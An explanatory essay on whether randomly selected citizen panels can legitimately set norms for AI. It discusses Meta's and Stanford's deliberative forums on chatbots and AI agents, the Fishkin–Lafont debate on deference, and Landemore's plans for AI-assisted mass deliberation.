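# Can Minipublics Legitimately Set Norms for AI? Fishkin, Landemore and Lafont

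## What is a minipublic, and what happened when people were asked about AI in one?

A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually selected at random to mirror a whole population, who study an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Governments have convened them for decades to learn what ordinary people think about a hard question once they have had time to look into it. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, whose members may meet over several weekends and write joint recommendations. A deliberative poll is shorter, often a single weekend. Participants individually answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, without writing joint recommendations, and the organisers publish how the answers changed.

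Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has run forums of this kind since 2022, and *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes others that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Many of these projects concern AI norms, which are rules or principles on how people should build and use AI systems and how the systems should behave. An AI norm can be an international standard or a line in a company's written principles for its chatbot.

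Whether a minipublic may set norms for AI is a question about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightly made even when they disagree with it, as when their party loses a fair election. Perceived legitimacy is whether people in fact regard a decision as rightly made, which surveys can measure. The two can differ, because people may applaud a rigged decision without knowing it was rigged, or resent a fair one. So if users trust a company more after it consults the public, that is evidence of perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show whether the company's decisions are legitimate.

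Minipublics also differ in how much power they have. An advisory minipublic gives its conclusions to a parliament, ministry or company, which can ignore them. An empowered minipublic's conclusions take effect without the wider citizenry first debating and deciding on them. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, thinks a good sample of the public, once informed, can represent what the whole public would think under the same conditions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks randomly selected assemblies could make law for everyone, provided they stay open to the rest of the public. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that giving minipublics the power to decide makes a political system less legitimate, because it requires everyone else to defer blindly to the few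 who took part.

The AI forums described here were all advisory.

### How a deliberative poll works

The fullest public record of a deliberative poll on AI is of the forum that Meta held in October 2023 with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Participants considered what principles should guide how chatbots deal with their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers ran it.

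The polling firm YouGov gave a first questionnaire to some 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third of them said they were interested in joining an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and assigned another 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the first questionnaire and a second one without a discussion in between. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 per cent) took part.

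Before the event, participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that covered 38 proposals and gave arguments for and against them. They could also watch a video version during the event. They met by video in groups of about ten, each country in its own language, and discussed the proposals. Democracy Technologies, a news site that sent an observer, described a discussion of love affairs between people and chatbots. One speaker had no objection as long as the user knew the facts, and brought up the film *Her*. Another found the idea creepy, then wondered whether it might at least do less harm than prostitution.

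An automated moderator on Stanford's online platform chaired these groups instead of a human. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not yet volunteered to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group from one proposal to the next. Towards the end of a session, it also guides the group in drafting questions for the experts. Automating these procedural tasks made it practical to run 166 small groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*). In 2023 the moderator did not summarise what people said or propose compromises.

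The small groups alternated with plenary sessions in which a panel of experts with competing views answered the questions the groups had agreed on. After the weekend, the participants and the control group filled in the second questionnaire.

The effect of taking part is the change in participants' average rating of a proposal, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), minus the change in the control group's rating over the same weeks. One proposal would have let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user. In Brazil, participants' rating of it fell from 5.08 to 4.02 while the control group's rose slightly, a difference of −1.15, the largest in the forum. In Germany, participants' rating fell almost as much, by 0.91, but the control group's also fell, by 0.45. About half of the German participants' drop was therefore unrelated to deliberation,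 and the rest was too small to be statistically significant.

### Meta's forums on generative AI

Meta had already tried the method on a much larger scale in a 2022 forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform.

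The 2023 forum applied the same design to chatbots. A few of the results that Chang and colleagues report, as percentages of participants before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user (opposed) | 42.6 → 56.9 | 49.4 → 62.1 | 36.2 → 47.2 | 35.7 → 51.8 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete the history (in favour) | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
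| Design chatbots to be humanlike (in favour) | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, with no romance (in favour) | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |

Participants also learned about AI. The share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (produce false or nonsensical output) rose by 15.6 to 20.5 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States, and by 7.4 points in Brazil.

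Some of the rising support in the table comes from people who had no opinion at the start. Among Americans, "don't know" answers on the proposal about deleting one's history dropped from 10.6 to 2.5 per cent, while opposition fell by only 2.9 points. So more people formed a view over the weekend than switched from one view to another.

Of 36 ratings in each country, the change among participants differed significantly from the change in the control group on eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the threshold the lab used, so the American evidence that deliberation changed opinion is thin, apart from a few proposals about data and consent. The lab would reply that an opinion that does not change after a weekend of counter-arguments is also worth knowing about, which seems right. Still, on many of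 these questions an ordinary survey of the same people would have given Meta much the same answer.

Chang and colleagues call the results generalisable to the population of each country, which is probably too strong. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and the weighting corrected for traits such as age, gender and education, but not for interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. Around 60 per cent of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, less than a year after its release, which suggests that people curious about AI were more likely to take part. Comparison with the control group doesn't solve this problem, because that group also consisted of volunteers.

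Even if the sample had been perfect, and nearly nine in ten Spaniards really would, on reflection, want the power to delete their chat history, Meta would have learned something useful about Spaniards, but it would not follow that Meta had a duty to provide a delete button, or that a Spaniard who wanted some other arrangement had to accept this one. Turning a considered opinion into a binding rule requires an argument about who may decide for whom. The data don't provide one, and nobody outside the forum had asked these 1,545 people to act on their behalf.

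Meta announced the forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) as a way to gather feedback on the principles people want to see in new AI tools. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), it presented the results as a complement to what it hears from experts, academics and others.

The main source on what Meta did next is its own account, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026. Meta says that the results guided features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity, informed its approach to what chatbots remember, and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. These choices fit the participants' answers. Between 74 and 84 per cent of participants in each country wanted chatbots to use past conversations if the user knows about it, though Meta's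 phrase "overwhelming consensus" is generous when one American in seven was opposed. But majorities in all four countries already held that view before the forum began, and an outsider cannot tell whether Meta would have decided differently without the forum. The account is also selective, since it does not mention that more than 70 per cent of participants in every country supported limiting chatbots to friendly companionship.

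The next forum, in October 2024, was held in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and its subject changed from chatbots to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The organisers asked how agents should interact with users and how far they should offer proactive, personalised help. Participants accepted agents that remember earlier conversations, preferably where users actively choose whether they do, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture over a standard model. There were fewer than 200 participants per country on average, so a percentage for any one country has a margin of error of at least seven points.

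CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 per cent before the forum to 84 per cent after it, one of the clearer changes in behaviour. In several countries people also came away with a more favourable view of AI. This had also happened in 2023, when the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, and in an earlier poll, summarised by CDDRL, on the use of AI in refugee resettlement, welfare and parole. People may warm to AI as they learn about it, or a briefing that presents AI as a set of design choices may make it look more manageable than it is. A control group cannot separate these explanations, because its members never saw the briefing. The effect is also not uniform. Agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI rose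 in Europe and the United States in 2023 but fell in the 2024 countries.

Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised more this time. In the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they said they would publish more about how Meta uses the results, hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022, and support independent researchers who would evaluate the data. But Meta's account of the 2024 forum, also updated in March 2026, lists findings but no product decisions that came out of them.

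### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a joint deliberative poll with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In it, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how people should use AI agents and where the agents are most valuable. Civil society groups and academics, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials, and some also answered questions on the expert panels.

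The results reported in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* resemble those of Meta's forums. Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred this to having agents infer the norms from location or language. Both accounts give the direction of opinion but no before-and-after percentages, so readers cannot tell from them how much the discussion changed participants' views.

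The organisers had promised to publish the findings and hold public webinars about them. They were also frank about the commercial appeal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* told companies to expect better "product market fit" along with "trust and legitimacy with users". Legitimacy with users here means perceived legitimacy. None of the companies quoted when the results came out committed to adopting any of them. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on, and Meta's summary names no product that changed.

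In October 2025 the lab also tried the method on a statute, Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. It asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the law's proposals, with a control group for each sample (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Fifty-two people are too few to say much about Colorado, but in this case a legislature could enact the norms being discussed, and voters could hold the legislature to them.

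Meta held another forum in November 2025, on wearable devices, with 550 people in India and the United States. Among other questions, it asked them who should decide the rules or norms that govern the technology.

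## Do people who took no part have reason to accept the result?

Fishkin argues for acting on a deliberative poll because an informed sample shows what everyone would think if informed. The sample starts out with roughly the same opinions as the population, so if its members change their minds, other people given the same information would probably change theirs too. In *Cristina Lafont’s Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) argues that these results guide a government better than an ordinary poll, which mostly collects impressions of headlines from people who have had little reason to pay attention.

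Fishkin's main example is Japanese pensions. In 2011 Japan's government was considering whether to replace its pay-as-you-go system, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners, with one in which each worker would invest in a personal fund. Because Japan is ageing, fewer workers support more pensioners, and personal funds would spare the government that problem. In ordinary polls nearly 70 per cent of the public liked the idea. In the deliberative poll, support fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent, and participants became more willing to pay a higher consumption tax if the money went into the existing system. Fishkin attributes the change to people realising that their own pensions would depend on how their investments did. The government knew of the results and eventually followed the same logic, though it may have had other reasons.

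Fishkin compares choosing between the majorities before and after deliberation to choosing between a jury's votes before and after the trial. Nobody would convict on the first vote. But a jury has legal authority to decide its case, while the Japanese sample had no authority over pensions. The comparison shows that the opinion after deliberation deserves more weight, though it doesn't show that anyone had to accept it.

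Fishkin recognises that a deliberative poll lacks mass participation. He describes a trilemma in which familiar institutions cannot deliver political equality, deliberation and mass participation together, and achieving any two tends to undermine the third. A minipublic gives everyone an equal chance of selection and its members time to deliberate, but it leaves out nearly the whole population. Public meetings let anyone join the discussion, but the people who turn up are not representative. Elections and referendums count millions of votes equally, but a single vote hardly ever affects the result, so most voters have little incentive to study the issues.

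### Lafont's objection

Fishkin once wrote that deliberative polling leaves most of the population "largely untouched". Lafont's comment was "This is precisely the problem", to which Fishkin has since replied, "This is precisely the solution." Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, and in later replies to her critics, argues roughly as follows:

1. Laws coerce people. In a democracy everyone bound by a law has an equal right to be its co-author, so its supporters owe the others reasons that they can reasonably accept.
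2. Deliberation changes the opinions of the people in the minipublic, often drastically. It does not change the opinions of the wider public, who have not been through it.
3. The participants still disagree at the end. A non-participant knows that people with the same information came down on both sides, and she cannot tell which side she would have joined.
4. If the minipublic's decision binds her anyway, she must obey it with no reason to expect that it matches what she would have decided herself if informed. This is blind deference, and it is incompatible with self-government.

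In the third step, Lafont challenges the idea that we can trust the members of a minipublic because they are like us. She argues that someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty relief can't also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce. A representative sample includes some members who agree with Oxfam and others who agree with the Chamber, so its majority can't be like all of us.

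A defender could say instead that minipublics deserve power because they make better decisions than an uninformed public. Lafont asks why, in that case, the members should be a random sample of citizens. Experts might decide better still, and so might a group that included some foreigners or excluded people with a bias. If better decisions were enough to justify bypassing the public, it would also be hard to explain why the public should vote in elections. This argument is strong against anyone who defends minipublics on quality alone, but weaker against Fishkin, who wants a body that is both informed and representative. Lafont replies that the sample no longer resembles the public once it has deliberated. But it may still resemble what the public would think if informed, which is all Fishkin claims. Their real disagreement, as Lafont recognises, is over whether the opinions the public would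 hold if informed should take priority over the ones it holds now.

Several critics took "blind" to mean something Lafont had not intended, and Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, separates three senses of the word:

- **Politically blind** deference is deference with no reason to expect the decision to match what one would decide oneself if informed. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way.
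- **Reflectively blind** deference is deference for no reason at all.
- **Informationally blind** deference is deference by someone who knows nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects to political blindness. She accepts that voters who know nothing about interest rates can leave them to a party that shares their priorities. But someone who decides, after careful thought, to obey a body because it usually finds the correct answer is still politically blind, though not reflectively blind, because the correct answer may conflict with her interests and values. Lafont thinks that freely agreeing to defer does not solve this problem, just as people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they could withdraw the authorisation later.

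### The uses Lafont accepts

Lafont wants minipublics to contribute to public debate instead of replacing it. She distinguishes their uses by comparing a minipublic's conclusions with majority opinion and with the law.

In a contestatory use, the minipublic disagrees with majority opinion. A minority that has long claimed to have the better arguments can show that a representative sample came to share its view after hearing both sides. The minority can take that evidence to the media or include it in a brief to a supreme court. The result gives people a reason to reconsider the question, though it doesn't oblige the majority to change its mind.

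In a vigilant use, the minipublic and the public agree, but the law differs from what they want. Lafont's example is background checks for gun buyers in the United States. She says 85 per cent of the population supports them, but the legislature has failed to enact them. Politicians sometimes dismiss a popular policy by saying that voters don't understand the complications. They can hardly say this after a sample of voters has studied the complications and still supports the policy.

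Minipublics can also have an anticipatory use, for questions on which the public has no opinion yet. Lafont's examples include gene editing and trade agreements negotiated in secret. The minipublic's main task is then to identify decisions that could affect people's rights and welfare so much that the public needs to know about and debate them. The "don't know" answers at the start of Meta's 2023 forum suggest that many questions about AI are of this kind.

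It is less clear whether Lafont would ever accept an empowered minipublic. In 2017 she allowed that a minipublic might share power with an institution, such as the judiciary, that for good reasons does not put its decisions to the voters. But Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, rejects a similar proposal by the political theorist Hubertus Buchstein, who would let minipublics decide questions such as electoral reform, where politicians have a conflict of interest. She argues that if the decision ought to match what citizens want, the citizens themselves need to become informed, and if it needn't, a few experts could decide faster and more cheaply. This argument is not conclusive, because Buchstein wants to keep politicians from deciding matters in which they have a stake, and somebody, quite possibly a politician, has to appoint the experts.

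Fishkin asks where advice ends and power begins. A deliberative poll in Mongolia recommended changes to the constitution, some of which have become law, and he asks whether it had the kind of power Lafont opposes. Lafont answers that any institution with a function has some power, and that she objects only to power that connects a minipublic directly to the political system while bypassing the citizenry. She accepts, for example, an assembly that citizens convene to decide which of their proposals go to parliament. On cases like these the two are closer than their slogans suggest, since Fishkin mostly defends recommendations that elected authorities then choose to adopt.

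### Fishkin's replies

Fishkin argues that people who took no part need not follow the result blindly, because the organisers can publish the reasons for a large change of opinion. In Japan the reason was investment risk, which anyone can understand. He draws on John Stuart Mill's picture of a good parliament, where every citizen can find someone who puts her view as well as she could herself and can hear opponents answer it. If her side loses, she can see that it lost to what most representatives thought were better reasons.

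Lafont responds that a citizen who examines the reasons and finds them convincing is relying on her own judgement, no longer deferring to the minipublic. Other citizens will examine the same reasons and find that the majority rejected something they care about. This seems right. Publishing the reasons makes a minipublic a much better adviser, but it gives an unpersuaded reader little reason to accept a decision that already binds her. Fishkin could say the same of an unpersuaded reader of parliamentary debates, and he points out that most people live under constitutions they had no part in writing. But voters choose members of parliament partly for their views and can remove them at the next election, and they can do neither with people selected by lot.

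Later defenders of empowered minipublics think this makes too much of elections. Politicians often misjudge what their constituents want, whereas people selected by lot return to ordinary life and live under the rules they have made. Ancient Athens made officials chosen by lot account for their conduct after their term, and a modern assembly could do the same. Defenders also cite evidence that participants take their responsibilities seriously. Lafont replies that this evidence comes almost entirely from advisory bodies, and that she would expect this to change dramatically once participants held real power. No one can settle that point until there are more empowered minipublics to study. But even a conscientious assembly that explained itself afterwards could reach a decision most of the public opposed, and the public could not replace its members.

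Fishkin's more ambitious reply is to include everyone. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to take part in something like a deliberative poll, in local meetings of about 500 people. A whole electorate would need hundreds of thousands of these meetings. Fishkin thinks that online discussion with an automated moderator would greatly reduce the cost, and that the only real obstacle is a lack of political will. If all registered voters were invited, those who stayed away would do so by choice, and hardly anyone would have to accept the result of a deliberation they had been excluded from.

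Lafont wrote in 2017 that empowering minipublics in connection with something like Deliberation Day could be highly desirable. She and Fishkin disagree about what to do until mass deliberation is available. Fishkin treats the deliberative poll as a second-best option for that period. Lafont says she is happy with second-best options that bring a society closer to mass deliberation, but thinks that letting a few people decide for everyone else takes it further away. She also doubts that mass deliberation would make minipublics unnecessary, because there are too many complicated decisions for everyone to study them all. This is a difficulty for Deliberation Day too, since a yearly holiday could cover only a handful of questions and someone would still have to decide the rest.

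Fishkin (2025) returns to the larger goal in *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, a book that ends with a plan for combining elections with deliberation. According to Political Science Now, the American Political Science Association's news site, he argues that deliberation could counter extreme partisanship and the manipulation of public opinion if it were frequent and widespread enough. *Review of Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025) describes the book as a toolbox that includes digital platforms, reviews of ballot propositions, and experiments in schools and corporations, as well as minipublics. So Fishkin now shares more of Lafont's aim than the 2020 exchange might suggest, though a broader programme doesn't answer her question about people bound by a deliberation they missed.

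Fishkin also argues that the objection applies to Lafont's own proposals. Lafont relies heavily on judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate basic rights, because it lets any citizen demand a justification for a law. But hardly anyone brings such a case, and everyone else has to live with the ruling, just as they would with a minipublic's decision. Rulings can also be bad, and Fishkin's example is the US Supreme Court's decision to strike down key provisions of the Voting Rights Act.

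Lafont answers that the number of people who sue matters less than the effect on public debate. One litigant can force the whole country to discuss whether a law is just, and a litigant who loses receives a reasoned judgment that she can challenge later. Minipublics differ from courts here, because any citizen can try to start a lawsuit but nobody can choose to be drawn by lot. This difference doesn't count against a minipublic whose decisions courts could review, since citizens would keep the right to challenge them. Defenders of empowered minipublics add that Lafont applies a double standard when she judges courts by the debate they provoke and minipublics by how few people sit in them. A minipublic whose decisions took effect might well provoke more debate than one that a government could ignore.

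### What a vote of 65 to 35 tells a non-participant

The political philosopher Robert Goodin objects that a person can have good reasons of her own for deferring to a majority. He imagines a citizen who accepts a 1969 proof by Michael Taylor and Douglas Rae that, under certain conditions, she will get her way most often under majority rule. Lafont concedes that this citizen does not defer blindly, because she supports majority rule in order to get her own values enacted into law. But Lafont still thinks a citizen is politically blind if she defers because majorities tend to be correct.

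Lafont maintains that someone who took no part in a minipublic has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does. A simple calculation, which is neither Lafont's nor Fishkin's, suggests otherwise. Suppose that a perfectly representative sample deliberates and splits 65 to 35. If the whole population had deliberated in the same way, about 65 per cent would have sided with the majority, so a citizen who knows nothing else about herself has about a 65 per cent chance of being one of them. By Lafont's definition, deference is no longer politically blind once there is some reason to expect a match, and a 65 per cent chance is some reason. Because her standard is what the citizen would decide if informed, an informed sample is also better evidence than a referendum in which most voters have not studied the question.

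People who took no part can have very little reason to accept the result. In Meta's 2023 forum, 51.8 per cent of the American participants ended up opposed to letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Even if the sample had been perfectly representative, an American who did not take part would have had little more than an even chance of agreeing with that majority.

Most people know something else about themselves, which can raise or lower the odds that they would have agreed with the result. A Japanese citizen who favoured personal pension funds could look at the participants who began with the same opinion. Support fell from 69 per cent to 29, so at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58 per cent, must have changed their minds. She can infer that she would probably have done so too. But suppose that in the 65 to 35 case a tenth of the population belongs to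 a religious minority, and only 20 per cent of that minority supports the decision, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. The total is still 65 per cent, but a member of the minority who knows these figures can expect only a one in five chance that she would agree with the decision. Organisers who want outsiders to rely on a result should therefore publish how opinion changed within different groups, at least where the groups are large enough for the figures to be reliable.

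In a note to her reply to Goodin, Lafont gives another answer, that citizens probably care more about what is at stake when they lose than about how often they get their way. Someone with a 65 per cent chance of agreeing with each of ten decisions should expect to lose three or four of them. If one of those takes away a basic freedom, six or seven wins on lesser matters are poor compensation. The average also does not show how the losses are distributed, and the same 35 per cent could lose every time. These are good reasons to keep basic rights out of the reach of a simple majority, in parliaments and referendums as much as in minipublics, but they do not show that a minipublic should decide nothing.

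The arithmetic does not affect the first step of Lafont's argument, that people are owed reasons for the rules that bind them. Suppose a minipublic votes to permit gene editing of human embryos. A citizen may learn that she would probably have agreed and still not know whether the practice is acceptable because it is harmless or because the lives it saves outweigh the risks. This matters because each reason would commit her to different views on other questions. She can read the minipublic's reasons and judge whether they persuade her, but if the decision has already taken effect, it will bind her whatever she concludes.

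## Could AI-assisted deliberation answer the objection by including everyone?

Landemore would give randomly selected citizens far more power than Fishkin would. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that a democracy can represent its people without elections, which tend to fill parliaments with the wealthy and well educated. She prefers random selection for the legislature, though she would accept an elected executive and expects any real reform to mix elections with lotteries.

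That body is the open minipublic, an assembly of between 150 and about a thousand people. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen picks out its four parts in a symposium on the book that Jane Mansbridge introduced:

1. A lottery selects the members, who can take up any subject.
2. Citizens without a seat can propose laws and challenge existing ones.
3. A permanent online platform collects ideas from the public and lets people discuss them.
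4. The whole electorate votes on central issues in referendums.

Landemore holds that a body is democratic if everyone has equal access to it, but that its legitimacy depends on whether the people have authorised it to decide. An assembly chosen by a fair lottery among a company's users would be democratic in this sense, but nobody would have authorised it to bind the other users. In her reply in the Mansbridge symposium, Landemore says that the whole system needs moments of mass authorisation through referendums, which include everyone at once, whereas a rotating lottery treats people equally over time. She is less sure how often referendums should happen and would leave that mostly to citizens, who could start one by collecting signatures.

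Critics say that a single vote to adopt rule by lottery can't be enough, because people would be voting to give up control of every later decision. Landemore answers that they keep control by calling further referendums. The critics reply that a repeal comes late and takes a lot of work, and that citizens would have to follow what the assembly was doing, which is harder without party leaders arguing in public. They conclude that the scheme still demands blind deference, because most laws would probably take effect without a referendum, and someone who had no part in them would have to trust the assembly because its members were people like her.

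How far a non-participant can trust an assembly's resemblance to the public depends on the sample. Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, points out in the symposium that 80 per cent of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly declined to take part, as did well over 90 per cent in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, the well educated had more than double their proportionate share of the seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare can correct much of this, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. The comparison with parliaments is fair, but an assembly that is more representative than parliament may still be too poor a sample for a non-participant to estimate her chance of agreeing with its result.

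Members may not see themselves as anyone's representatives. Of the 150 people in France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, 22 said they spoke for the public, 25 for people like themselves, and 35 per cent only for themselves. Lafont compares the idea of "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. In both cases, a claim to be like the people replaces accountability to them.

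### Why Landemore turns to AI

Landemore accepts that legitimacy suffers when most people are left out of deliberation. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, however, she joins Fishkin in criticising Lafont's reliance on the courts, which she calls surprisingly elitist. She looks for a way to let far more people take part in deliberation themselves. But people can exchange reasons properly only in small groups, and she thinks this stops working somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred participants.

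Landemore's main example of an attempt to go further is France's Great National Debate of 2019, which President Macron launched in response to the Yellow Vest protests over a fuel tax. In two months, around 500,000 people attended some 10,000 local meetings, and the government's website collected 1.9 million contributions. She estimates that about 1.5 per cent of the population took part.

Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented at the local meetings, while few of the working-class people who had started the protests came. The meetings had no facilitators to make sure everyone could speak. The website did not let people reply to one another, so most participation there was not deliberation. Afterwards, analysts had to make sense of web posts, letters, handwritten grievance books and the conclusions of 21 randomly selected assemblies, and the organisers had not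 planned how to combine them. Landemore thinks the random assemblies produced the most promising deliberation, but they involved only about 1,400 people.

AI could help with several of these problems by moderating discussions, translating, checking facts and grouping similar arguments so that people can follow them more easily. Landemore describes Stanford's automated moderator, which Meta's forums used, as little more than "a smart clock", but expects later systems to do more. Translation alone could save a lot of money, since a 2009 deliberative poll at the European Parliament needed a large number of translators for 23 languages. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly argues that each additional participant costs little when a model does the reading and sorting that would otherwise need teams of trained facilitators.

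Landemore considers putting hundreds of thousands of people into one online forum, but fears that most would scroll passively through other people's comments. She prefers many randomly selected assemblies whose members would rotate into new groups. Including all 67 million French people would take 670,000 assemblies of 100, and the organisers would have to reshuffle them many times before everyone had talked to everyone else. She suggests that 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough to count as mass deliberation, though she admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

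Even 10 per cent would mean 6.7 million people for each question, and the other 90 per cent would still be in the position Lafont describes. The extra millions would not make the result a much better guide to what everyone would think, because a good sample of a few thousand is already a good guide. The advantage would come over time, because if a different tenth of the population deliberated on each question, everyone could have a turn within ten questions, and people would know from experience how such groups reach their conclusions.

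### The plan for a global AI constitution

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposed a faster route for questions about AI itself, because she thinks there may not be time to begin with assemblies. She wants to produce a global AI constitution that states what people want AI to do and what it should never do. She divides the work into three tiers.

AI companies would first consult people around the world through their chatbots and produce an interim draft within months. People would then discuss and revise that draft together online in real time, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, and a global citizens' assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If AI advanced too quickly for the later stages, the world would at least have the interim draft.

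### Consultation through chatbots

Reaching enough people is no longer the main obstacle. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. She also notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude in 159 countries within a week.

She concedes that even a huge group of respondents may be unrepresentative, and that a document based on their answers would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This shows that a flawed beginning can be repaired, but not that women at the time had good reason to accept what the men had decided.

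The people who answer may also be unusually comfortable with AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks such as moderating a discussion or summarising arguments to 1,850 people in Germany, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would perform each one. When the task was assigned to AI, people's willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower, against an overall average of 3.95, and their rating of the quality of deliberation was 0.29 points lower.

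These effects are small, roughly 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), but they came mainly from people who thought AI risky or saw little benefit in it. People with favourable attitudes showed little or no reluctance. This might not matter much in a consultation about parking, but in one about what AI should never do, the people with the most objections would be the most likely to stay away. However, the respondents had only read descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying AI-assisted deliberation.

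The AI may also distort people's answers when it summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which several language models summarised written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and they varied with the order in which the models received the opinions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that models may misread or overlook comments in less formal language because they often learn to summarise from news articles and government reports. This would disadvantage people with less education. Landemore proposes publishing results by region so that disagreements between, say, Africa and Europe remain visible, but this would not protect a minority within a region.

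Landemore also acknowledges that the models favor some values over others. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with respondents to the World Values Survey in 88 countries. Some models gave answers more secular or more individualist than those of any society in the survey. And if a single model wrote the draft, outsiders who wanted to know how it had turned millions of answers into a text would have to rely on one company's product. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a handful of companies would still control all the models.

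Even if engineers solved all these problems and the draft summarised everyone's answers perfectly, the people who gave them might still not have deliberated. Lafont's argument about the reasons people owe one another concerns minipublics, but it can be extended to chatbots. Someone who answers an AI interviewer gives her reasons to a machine. She doesn't hear from the people her proposal would harm or have to answer them, and they learn what she thinks only as part of a summary. If the draft goes against her, she is no better placed to accept it than someone who wasn't in a minipublic is to accept its conclusions. She may be worse placed, because the majority that outvoted her may not have heard any counter-arguments.

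Landemore reaches much the same conclusion in her earlier paper. She does not count an AI's combination of written opinions as deliberation, because legitimacy is supposed to come from the exchange of reasons. She allows only that such a picture of opinion might be a starting point, which is how the 2026 plan uses it. An interviewer could do somewhat better by presenting each respondent with other people's objections and asking for a reply, though respondents would still hear each other's reasons only secondhand.

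*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether being interviewed makes people more willing to accept defeat. It reports an experiment with 181 people in the United States on three employment policies, one of them a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some used an interactive display that showed where other participants stood and played recordings of their experiences. Others did both or neither. The researchers showed each participant a decision that went against her vote.

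The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on their trust in the outcome. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. The researchers suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. These estimates are rough, because each group had fewer than 50 people, and they concern perceived legitimacy. Still, they give little reason to expect that people will accept a decision they dislike because a chatbot asked for their views.

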